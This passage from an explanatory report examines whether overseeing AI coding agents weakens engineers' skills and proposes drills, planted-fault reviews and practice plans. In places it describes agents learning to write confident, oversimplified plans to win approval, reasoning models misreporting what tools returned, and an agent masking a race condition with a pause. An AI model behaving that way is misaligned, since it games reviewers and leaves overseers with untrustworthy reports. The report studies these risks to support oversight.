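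The losses also didn't grow steadily over time. The average d was −1.01 after one to seven days, −0.65 after one to three months and −1.03 after six months to a year. This is probably because studies with different intervals used different tasks. The figure for more than a year comes from only three results. A team can't use these averages to estimate how many months an engineer can go without practice.

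Mental tasks showed a larger loss of skill (−1.15) than physical ones (−0.75). The loss was also much larger on tasks that tested accuracy (−1.00) than on those that tested speed (−0.32). Diagnosing an outage is mental work in which a wrong answer can do more harm than a slow one, so it resembles the tasks that people forgot most.

It is less clear which of an engineer's skills would decline first. Earlier reviews concluded that people forget fixed sequences, such as a checklist, faster than open-ended tasks, such as problem solving. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but they suspect this was because most of the open-ended tasks in their data were mental. So an engineer might forget the steps of a database recovery before she forgets how to investigate a fault, or the reverse.

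*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* drew 88% of its data from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 111 results relevant to training at work, found a much smaller average loss, −0.38, and no clear linear relationship with the length of the break. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) used 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months without using the skill if the test measures accuracy, and after about 13 months if it measures speed. But it covers skills that involve movement, so its estimates apply only loosely to programming.

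These analyses mainly concern people who stopped using a skill. Arthur and colleagues even left out studies in which people rehearsed the task in their heads. An agent owner who reads code every day still gets some practice, so her skills should decline more slowly than those of the people studied, if at all.

### Pilots who supervise an autopilot

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. In an early experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, pilots who had not flown at all for four months could still read the instruments and control the aircraft well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures.

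*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. In a simulator, the pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), then by hand without it. The researchers counted how often the pilots strayed from the assigned course, speed or altitude.

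The pilots' hand-flying skills remained good, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the descent towards the airport, they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 8% of cases with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant.

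During an aborted landing, the pilots missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic throttle, but in only 2 of 32 without the flight director. The researchers think the pilots may have had too much to do. They also suggest that pilots may not fully understand how the automatic throttle behaves when the autopilot is off, which could explain the speed errors during the descent. Pilots with this problem would need to learn more about the system rather than practice steering more.

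The mental tasks caused more frequent and more serious problems. Pilots had to recognise failed instruments after the researchers had secretly switched off the warnings. They also had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, which none of them had practised recently. While navigating this way, they missed an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with average altitude errors of less than 1,000 feet when they flew by hand along a route from the computer.

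The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while automation was flying tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively involved in supervising. Similarly, an engineer who works out what she expects an agent to find, then compares it with the agent's answer, may keep more of her skill than one who only reads the answer.

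But the study doesn't establish this. Pilots who know navigation well may find it easier to follow what the computer is doing. The researchers also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they couldn't measure decay directly. All 16 pilots said they had trained extensively with radio beacons, so they had probably learned the skill, but they may have been better at some parts of it than others.

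Pilots may also need practice to maintain their hand-flying skills. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' recent manual practice correlated with how well they controlled the aircraft, but pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often. Casner and colleagues also saw signs of some decline in hand-flying among the pilots they studied.

### Doctors after a few months with AI

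The most direct evidence that AI weakens experts' skills comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

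These doctors already had the skill, so this study offers evidence about skill decline that experiments with learners can't. But it was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods. For example, the patients may have differed. The clinics also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise an adenoma, especially if she still does many examinations unaided. She may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to highlight something, a habit she could perhaps drop within days. To separate these explanations, researchers could introduce the tool at clinics in a random order. They could also have the doctors judge recorded examinations after being told that no AI will help.

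### Learning a new library with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. The participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other parts of the program run. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

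Anthropic reports that the AI group scored 50% on average and the group that coded by hand scored 67%. Both publications call the AI group's score "17%" lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group earned about a quarter fewer points. The exact gap is uncertain, because the paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and Anthropic's chart shows about 65% for the group that coded by hand. The difference was fairly large (d = 0.74) and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

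The AI group saved little time in return. It finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI did help people finish, since all of its users completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to resolve them alone. An assistant that prevents or fixes errors also takes away practice in fixing them. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes the same loss in everyday work. Developers used to look up an error, read explanations, weigh several solutions and write one they could justify, but now they can paste the error into an agent and get a fix in seconds. Weak debugging skills are especially worrying in people who will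 have to repair failures. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so this finding is weaker evidence than their overall result.

The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
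| Asked a question or two, then let it take over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

By these figures, the 12 people who used the assistant to understand the work averaged about 69%, and the other 12 about 33%. The first average is close to that of the group without AI, but this doesn't show that AI is harmless when people ask good questions. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better learners from the start. If so, they would have scored above the other group's average if they had also worked without AI, and the assistant may have lowered their scores too. The groups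 are also too small to be strong evidence, and the 86% score comes from only two people.

The experiment measures the failure to acquire a skill. None of the participants had used Trio before, so they had no knowledge of it to lose, and their general programming skills may not have changed. Tom Smykowski, a blogger quoted by InfoQ (2026), makes this objection, arguing that the study shows how AI affects learning new things, not how it affects programmers in general. The quiz also followed within minutes, so it can't show whether the difference would last.

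The result still matters for experienced engineers, because they have to keep learning. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for seven years or more, and people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. When an agent uses an unfamiliar library, the agent's owner is in a similar position to these participants. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents, but they expect a greater loss with them than with their chat assistant, because owners have fewer questions to think through.

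### When AI helps people learn

Other trials have had mixed results. Fan's review includes one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school math students. Access to an AI tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but they then scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without it. A second version of the tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores even more, and the researchers detected no loss on the exam. They assigned the two versions at random, so this trial is better evidence than Shen and Tamkin's groups that the way the AI helps matters.

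Some of the harm may last. In another trial that Fan describes, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied the usual way. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also reports weak evidence (one-sided p < 0.10) that people with cheap AI help improved less at logic puzzles than people with none.

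AI can also improve learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gave some students access to AI while they studied, then tested everyone without it. Students without AI improved by 1.02 standard deviations in one session, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, but there was still a benefit when the researchers excluded them. According to Fan, mainly the students who asked for explanations benefited, while those who had AI write text for them lost their gains once they had to work without it.

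In a trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. An AI judged their attempts and gave advice, but didn't do the task for them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. An agent could help an engineer in the same way, by letting her diagnose a fault first and then criticising her answer.

The evidence suggests that learners lose most when AI does the thinking they need to practise. Fan considers this plausible but not yet established, because no trial has randomly assigned people to do more or less of the thinking themselves. Researchers can only assign the tool, and people may use one that gives hints as passively as one that gives answers. Fan also argues that nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening skills across the population, since the trials are small and the companies with data on millions of conversations don't test what their users can do without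 AI.

### Experienced developers without AI

To find out whether agents erode developers' existing skills, researchers would need to test experienced developers without AI and retest them several months later, with some continuing to work by hand in the meantime. No such study of professional developers appears to have been published by October 2026, so the evidence on skill decay in software comes mostly from developers' own reports.

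For *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) interviewed 10 junior and 10 senior engineers, gave the juniors a debugging task and had some of the seniors review the juniors' work. Both groups worried about losing skills and not understanding their code. On unfamiliar work, juniors often relied too heavily on agents or struggled to correct their mistakes, while seniors used agents more selectively and drew on instincts they had formed before AI. The seniors may therefore be relying on skills from earlier practice, as Bainbridge feared, but the study can't show whether those instincts are fading.

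Anthropic's August 2025 survey of its own engineers and researchers has the same limitation. Some of the 132 respondents feared that their deeper technical skills would weaken, while others said that Claude let them work in areas they had previously avoided. People can easily misjudge their own skills in either direction. An engineer may think her skills have declined because she types less code, or think they haven't because an agent corrects her mistakes without her noticing.

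Competitive programming comes closer to a direct measurement because contests regularly record performance. In *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Fan looked for a style of practice typical of people who use AI and found it in newer groups of competitors. The difference didn't come from established competitors changing their habits. Fan reports that this style predicted smaller gains in skill among people who used AI as a substitute for their own work, but not among those who used it as a complement. Again, this is evidence about how people learn, and it doesn't show that established programmers got worse.

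### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four main steps:

1. People who delegate work to agents spend less time looking for evidence, questioning claims and building up knowledge.
2. Without this practice, experts lose skills and beginners never develop them.
3. People with weaker skills and less grasp of what is happening oversee agents less well. They rely on shortcuts, for example by taking fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer is right.
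4. If companies train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals reward output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. This makes careful oversight even harder.

Delegation can reduce practice. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, AI users spent less time coding and encountered fewer errors. But how much practice an owner loses depends on how she uses the agent. She can also get new practice from its mistakes, particularly if she works out the cause herself instead of asking the agent to try again.

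The claim about beginners has good support, at least for people who let AI do the work, but the claim about experts has less. Research on skill decay shows that people forget mental skills they stop using, and the pilots' trouble with navigation suggests that this can happen even when automation does only part of a job. Neither shows how quickly the skills of a developer who still reads code would decline. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. This is poor evidence of a lasting loss, because a person whose brain does less while a machine is helping may still write just as well without it.

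The evidence also doesn't directly show that weaker skills lead to worse oversight. Someone who can't debug a library will plausibly miss an agent's mistakes in it, and Shen and Tamkin chose quiz questions that resemble the work of checking AI-written code. However, they didn't ask participants to supervise an agent, so they couldn't count the faults each group would have missed. The shortcuts are weak evidence of this link, because highly skilled people take them too. The experienced developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews trusted passing tests mostly to save effort, and they may have been able to check the code properly.

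The feedback loop is the most speculative part, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Suppose an agent proposes two plans for the address change. In one, it lists every risk to the live database. In the other, it claims in two confident sentences that the change is safe. If tired owners approve the second plan more often, and the agent's developer trains it to win approval, it will learn to write more plans of that kind. The loop would be much weaker if the developer trained the agent mainly on whether its code passed independent tests. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred AI models that flattered them, which makes the loop believable, but they don't report measuring the whole loop.

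The loss also comes mostly from delegation, not from oversight as their phrase implies. If Casner and colleagues are right about engagement, a pilot who checks each of the computer's steps may keep her skills better than one who lets her mind wander. Likewise, an engineer who reviews an agent's code closely may learn a lot from it. The person most at risk is someone who is responsible for an agent but hardly looks at what it does.

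### Whether the lost skills still matter

Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because people can easily correct syntax errors with an AI query or a web search. An engineer who forgets the syntax of a rarely used command loses a few seconds. Whether a skill is still needed depends on what happens when the automation is wrong or unavailable. A pilot needs to navigate without the flight computer only if the computer fails, but then the skill may be essential. On-call responders need debugging skills for the same reason, at least as long as agents sometimes misdiagnose outages.

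People also develop new skills. Engineers who use agents get practice in describing a task precisely, dividing it into pieces and recognising when an agent is stuck. Some respondents to Anthropic's survey took on work they couldn't have done before. The new skills help prevent failures, but they don't replace the old ones in an emergency. An engineer who writes excellent instructions may still be unable to tell whether an agent has found the real cause of an outage.

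Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This makes the user's task harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Agents have existed for only a few years, and the people in most experiments had minutes or weeks to get used to the tools.

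A stronger objection is that agents may improve faster than people lose ability. The number of faults that reach customers is

escaped faults = changes × share that are faulty × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

A decline in reviewers' skill doesn't necessarily make software less reliable, because agents may improve enough to offset it. Suppose 2% of 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones, so 4 escape. If a better agent halves the share of faulty changes to 1% but reviewers catch only 60% of them, 4 still escape (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.4). If the share fell to 0.4%, only 4 would escape even if reviewers caught none.

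This works only if the team doesn't use the better agent to make many more changes. At 2,000 changes, 8 faults would escape in the second case. The formula also counts a misspelt label and a deleted customer database as one fault each, and it leaves out recovery. If outages become half as frequent but engineers take three times as long to repair each one, customers spend 50% more time without the service.

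Agents may also improve unevenly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which training models to reason better made them more likely to invent tools that don't exist or misreport what a tool returned. Such an agent could write better code than its predecessor and still give the on-call responder a worse account of what it did. A team can track an agent's faults in the team's records, but it won't know whether its engineers could repair an outage without the agent unless they sometimes try.

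## Training and practice for people who must intervene

Engineers can practise taking over from an agent before they have to do it in a real outage. Taking over requires several abilities, and an exercise mostly improves the ability it covers. For example, an engineer who is good at tracing faults may never have restored a database.

| Ability | Exercise | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a fault and coordinating the response | Game day or role-played incident | The team limits the damage quickly and finds the real cause |
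| Recovering data | Restoration drill | The restored data is complete, and the team knows how long the work takes |
| Coding and debugging | Real work without agents | The engineer can find and explain a fault alone |
| Reviewing changes | Planted faults | Reviewers catch the faults without rejecting many sound changes |
| Being on call | Shadowing an experienced responder | The newcomer reaches a sound diagnosis independently |

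### Incident exercises

A game day is a planned exercise in which a team responds to a simulated or deliberately caused failure. The cheapest kind is a role-play that needs only a meeting room. Google calls its version the "Wheel of Misfortune", and Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, a chapter on training the engineers who keep its services running, explains how to run it:

1. A game master prepares a scenario, such as an old outage that newer colleagues never saw or an imagined failure of a new feature.
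2. The game master picks two people to be on call and announces an alert.
3. The two say what they would check or change, and the game master tells them what they would see. If they call another team, the game master plays that team.
4. They have 30 to 60 minutes to find the cause while their colleagues watch. The game master steers them away from false trails if necessary.

Some Google teams run outage exercises every week. An exercise can also simulate the pressure of a real outage, so Barry, a Google engineer, recommends adjusting the stress to the trainee.

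Role-play does not require trainees to find the right log or type a command, so Google also has them repair a real system, a spare copy of a service that receives artificial traffic. An experienced engineer breaks it, for instance with a wrong setting or a memory leak, and the trainees have to find and fix the fault.

Once a quarter, Google's search team slowly disables parts of a server cluster. Before each step, the participants predict what will happen and explain why. Afterward, they compare their predictions with the monitoring data. The exercise regularly uncovers new bugs. It could be particularly useful after agents have rewritten part of a system, because a wrong prediction shows an engineer where her knowledge is out of date.

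Another Google class prepares students well for code that no colleague wrote. They imagine that everyone who runs Google News has disappeared, so they have to trace a user's request through the servers and diagram the system without help. Each student then does the same for a system at work and shows the diagram to a senior colleague, who may also learn from it that the system has changed.

The chapter describes Google's practice but gives no data on whether it shortens outages. *Get Your Non-SREs Oncall Ready!* (van Winkel and Lipinski, 2024) gives some figures for a version of the repair exercise that the two Google engineers adapted for engineers outside the reliability teams. Groups of students repair a photo service built for training. One student acts as the teaching assistant, with a written solution and a video of an expert solving the problem. The drills had a net promoter score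 of 95% (the share of positive ratings minus the share of negative ones), and students took a "similar time" to limit the damage "where measurable".

That comparison was probably with the older course, which had a teacher, but the slides don't specify. If so, it suggests that Google can offer the exercise more cheaply without making it less effective. It doesn't show that graduates handle real outages better than colleagues who didn't take part. Google could test this by inviting randomly chosen engineers first and comparing their next few incidents with those of engineers still waiting for a place.

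### Restoration drills

In a restoration drill, engineers recover data from a backup while someone times them. The online shop could run one like this:

1. An engineer notes how many orders the live database contains at the time of the backup and picks a few to check later.
2. Someone other than the database expert restores the backup into an empty, isolated database, using only the written instructions. The expert watches and steps in only if the work stops.
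3. The group compares the count with the original, opens the chosen orders and places a test order against the copy.
4. They correct every instruction that was wrong or missing, including whom to call at the hosting provider.

After losing his database, Grigorev wrote a program that tests every night whether a backup is readable. A drill also tests whether people can find the backup, have permission to use it and know how to check the result. PocketOS waited more than a day for someone who could reach the right backup. An automatic test of the backup file would not have revealed that delay. These cases show why a drill could help, but they don't measure how much time it saves.

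### What aviation does about manual flying

Airlines have faced the problem of unused skills for decades. On average, pilots fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Flightpath Management* (2022). US rules require airlines to train pilots in certain manoeuvres, such as taking off with a simulated engine failure and recovering from a stall. Pilots practise many of these in a simulator.

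In nonbinding guidance, the FAA recommends that airlines permit and encourage manual flying on ordinary flights, at least periodically for the entire departure and arrival. It says the captain should decide when manual flying is appropriate, considering the weather, the traffic and the crew's condition. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

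In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have their pilots practise manual flying, with uncertain results. The DOT Office of Inspector General examined the FAA's oversight in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). According to PBS, two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills* quotes the auditors' finding that the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots' manual flying time had increased.

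*Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), from the aviation training publisher Halldale, reports that some pilots fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor flight data, which may also lead them to avoid practice. An engineer whose manager counts merged pull requests has a similar reason to avoid working by hand.

Some evidence suggests that practice helps. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had 57 Airbus pilots fly a 45-minute approach and landing. The pilots' level of practice and training significantly affected how well they flew by hand. But the pilots also had different career histories, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

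The kind of training matters too. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's real skill. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained two groups of pilots on an aircraft model that was largely unfamiliar to them. One group knew which control problems they would face, while the other had to work them out as they happened (Inside Science). In a later surprise test, the pilots with unpredictable training used the throttle and airspeed more effectively (PsyPost, 2018).

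Only ten pilots received the unpredictable training, and a simulator test can't show whether it prevents accidents. Still, the experiment is a good reason for game masters to keep their scenarios secret, because participants who already know that an exercise is about a full disk don't get to practise diagnosis.

### Coding and debugging without agents

A software team can follow the FAA's approach by choosing suitable moments for manual work. An engineer might take a bug that can wait until next week and diagnose and fix it without an agent. She can then give the same bug to an agent and compare the results. A live outage would be a bad time for this practice because any delay would affect customers.

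Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI, and suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The evidence for this in software is indirect. In one experiment, programmers who learned a new library without an AI assistant scored better on a later test than those who had one, but the experiment doesn't show how many hours of unassisted work an experienced engineer needs to keep an existing skill.

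Teams that lack a suitable bug could adapt the exercise that Feng and colleagues gave to junior engineers. Five senior engineers suggested problems from their own work and rated how well each would reveal the knowledge that comes with experience. The researchers built the chosen problem into a web application and hid its error messages, because real faults often produce none. The juniors had 30 minutes and could use an agent, but a team that wants to practise debugging would remove it.

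### Planted faults

Airports use threat image projection to keep security screeners alert to rare dangers. An X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message appears saying that the threat was artificial. Screeners therefore see more threats than passengers bring, and the airport can measure how many of the artificial ones they catch.

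To train code reviewers, an engineer could take a sound change, remove the check that stops customers from editing an address too late, and submit it to the normal review queue. The release system must block the change even if the reviewer approves it. The reviewer learns about the fault right after her decision, while she still remembers how she read the code. The team should also count how many sound changes she wrongly flags, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted fault.

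Baggage screening is an imperfect model for planting faults in code. An airport can project the same picture of a gun onto thousands of bags, but a realistic software fault has to fit the surrounding code, so someone usually has to make each one by hand. Reviewers may learn to recognise that person's style. Planted faults also include only those that someone thought of, so a good score doesn't show that reviewers would catch an agent's stranger mistakes. Reviewers who know that faults are planted may also be more suspicious than usual. Extra suspicion is partly the purpose, but in the experiments on rare targets, inserting short periods with many targets increased false alarms as well as detections.

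Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted faults "canaries", suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is too weak a signal to justify these responses. If reviewers catch 80% of planted faults and each sees eight, about 83% of reviewers will miss at least one (1 − 0.8⁸), so a team that reacted to every miss would soon be pulling aside or retraining most of its reviewers.

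### How often to practise

Research on forgetting gives a rough idea of how often people need a refresher. Suppose people keep losing half of what they gained in training every 6.5 months, the estimate for accuracy in skills that involve movement. The share that remains after t months is then

share remaining = 0.5^(t ÷ 6.5)

This gives 73% after three months and 28% after a year. Quarterly practice therefore seems a more sensible starting point than an annual course, but diagnosing software is a different kind of skill and may fade at a different rate. The intervals for Google's weekly role-plays and quarterly cluster exercise are also based on custom, and its chapter doesn't compare them with others.

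A team can adjust the interval between drills using its own results. If engineers restore a database as quickly and accurately after six months without practice as after three, they can do that drill less often. Engineers returning from a long absence need practice outside this schedule. The FAA asks airlines to plan how pilots regain their manual skills after short and long breaks, and a software team could similarly have returning engineers complete an exercise before they go back on call.

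### How juniors learn when agents take the simple tasks

Junior engineers used to learn a system by fixing simple bugs, which agents can now do faster. Some juniors will need work chosen for what it teaches, even if an agent could finish it sooner. Google already gives newcomers small projects like this. For example, a new engineer might add monitoring where the team has none, which forces her to compare how she thinks the system works with how it behaves.

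Google prepares newcomers for on-call duty in stages. They study a checklist of systems, with questions such as how to undo a faulty release. They may start with read-only access to the live system and gain permission to change it as they complete sections of the checklist. Next they receive copies of real alerts, at first only in working hours, while an experienced colleague remains responsible for handling them. The colleague later explains the reasoning behind each step. Finally, the newcomer handles the alerts, while the colleague diagnoses each problem separately and helps only if needed.

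Agents make it harder to learn by shadowing, because a newcomer who watches an agent fix routine incidents may see little human reasoning. The on-call engineer could ask the newcomer to write down a diagnosis before either of them reads the agent's.

Microsoft executives Russinovich and Hanselman argue in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* that agents speed up experienced engineers but slow down juniors, who lack the judgement to direct and check them. This encourages companies to hire only experienced engineers, which would eventually leave no one to replace them. Russinovich and Hanselman propose that companies keep hiring juniors, accept that this reduces output at first, and pair them with preceptors, who are experienced engineers trained to teach on real product work. According to LeadDev, the idea comes from nursing.

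One of their examples shows what a preceptor could teach. When a program kept crashing because of a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in a particular order, the agent inserted a pause. A pause can stop the crash from appearing in tests without removing the fault, so a junior engineer might accept it as a fix. An experienced engineer instead told the agent to add pauses that made the crash more reliable, and so easier to investigate.

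Each preceptor would teach three to five juniors for at least a year. Russinovich and Hanselman say the traditional ratio is around ten juniors per technical lead, so a company with 30 juniors would need six to ten preceptors instead of about three leads. The juniors' coding assistant would have a mode in which it asks questions before writing code, and the preceptor could read their conversations with it to find misunderstandings.

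InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes the article as a peer-reviewed opinion piece. It reports no trial of the programme. Its main examples from Microsoft concern the speed of AI-assisted work, including a project in which seven part-time engineers built a product preview in ten weeks, with AI writing 98% of the code. These examples support the claim that agents help experienced people, but they don't show that preceptors help juniors.

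The questioning mode has better support, since students in an earlier trial did well with a tutor that gave hints instead of answers. Reading juniors' conversations is riskier, because a junior who expects her preceptor to judge every question may stop asking basic ones. Feng and colleagues suggest a narrower "Prompt & Code Review", in which juniors document and justify only their key instructions to the agent. They had five senior engineers read juniors' anonymised prompt histories, but this was part of an interview study, so it doesn't show how much juniors in a working team would learn.

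### Breaks, rotation and incentives

Training won't help much if engineers are too tired to use it. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to enforce breaks, share long or high-stakes supervision among several people, and teach people to notice when their attention is fading. They also propose moving people between tasks so that nobody approves an agent's actions all day. Managers should reward careful oversight instead of output volume.

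Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these measures with software teams. Breaks have the best support from other settings, because a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in attention in Mackworth's clock experiments. An organisation that can adopt only one measure should probably schedule breaks rather than teach people about fatigue, although most reviewers can already pause when they like.

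Organisations could also check their records for signs of fading attention. If a reviewer spends less and less time on each change but approves the same share, she may be reading less carefully, though she may also have become faster or the changes may have become simpler. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people can learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that her manager tracks reading time can leave the page open without reading it.

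### A quarterly plan for a team of eight

The following plan is an illustration. The hours are assumptions, and no team has tested this particular combination.

| Activity | Hours per person | Measures of success |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration drill | 2 | Time to restore and check the data, number of missing records |
| Incident exercise without AI | 2 | Time until the damage stops, time to find the correct cause |
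| Incident exercise with a misleading AI diagnosis | 2 | Wrong diagnoses rejected, correct ones accepted |
| Fixing real bugs without agents | 4 | Whether the engineer can explain the cause to a colleague |
| Reviewing two changes with planted faults | 1 | Faults caught, sound changes wrongly flagged |
| Preparing the exercises | 2 on average | Problems found in a trial run |
| Total | 13 | |

The restoration drill takes place in the third week, the exercise without AI in the sixth and the one with AI in the ninth. For each incident exercise, the team splits into two groups of four, each with a game master, a responder, a commander and an observer who notes the times. The four responders and commanders from the sixth week swap roles with the other four in the ninth, so everyone responds or commands once a quarter.

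In the exercise with AI, each group gets two short cases. In one, orders from abroad fail, and the AI's report blames that morning's release and recommends a rollback. The real cause is an expired password for the currency service. Domestic orders run on the same release and still succeed, so the responders can find evidence against the diagnosis. In the other case, the AI's report is correct. Without this second case, people would learn to reject every diagnosis, which would be as useless as accepting them all.

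Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI's. Responders therefore write down the most likely cause, then read the report and name one check that could prove it wrong. Participants in the nurse study didn't reliably recognise misleading predictions even when they had the relevant data, so the exercise makes responders run a check instead of only looking at the evidence.

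The measures will be imprecise at first. If the team catches 12 of its 16 planted faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 93%. If it has caught 48 of 64 after a year, the range narrows to roughly 63% to 85%. The AI exercise produces only four decisions a quarter, so for a long time it will be useful mainly for revealing specific problems, such as a responder who has no access to the payment logs.

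### Whether the practice is worth its cost

The plan takes one hour a week per person, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week. For eight people, this is 104 hours a quarter, which costs $10,400 at an assumed $100 an hour, though some of those hours produce bug fixes that the team needs.

If agents improve and engineers rarely have to take over, much of this time could be wasted. Whether it is depends on how often takeovers happen, how much practice shortens them and what an hour of failure costs:

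benefit per quarter = takeovers × hours saved per takeover × cost of an hour of failure

Suppose practice saves one hour per takeover. A company that loses $5,000 an hour during an outage needs about two takeovers a quarter to recover the cost of practice, while one that loses $100,000 an hour needs only about one every two and a half years. If practice saves only ten minutes, both need six times as many takeovers. The time saved is the most uncertain number because the evidence for these exercises doesn't include a measured effect on real outages.

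Practice has less benefit when takeovers are rare, but each takeover is also harder because engineers get less experience from real incidents. InfoQ makes this argument for game days and simulations. A team that handles a different kind of incident every week already gets much of this practice and could drop some of the exercises. A team that hasn't had an incident for a year may need them more, but only if its next failure could be expensive or permanent.

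The team can also give its agents the same exercises on a spare system to test whether it still needs people who can take over. If the agents repeatedly repair faults they haven't seen before and recognise when they are wrong, it would make sense to cut the four hours of manual bug fixing first. The restoration drill should be the last exercise the team cuts, because it takes only two hours per person and tests the backups as well as the engineers. The team would need to test the backups even if an agent typed the commands.
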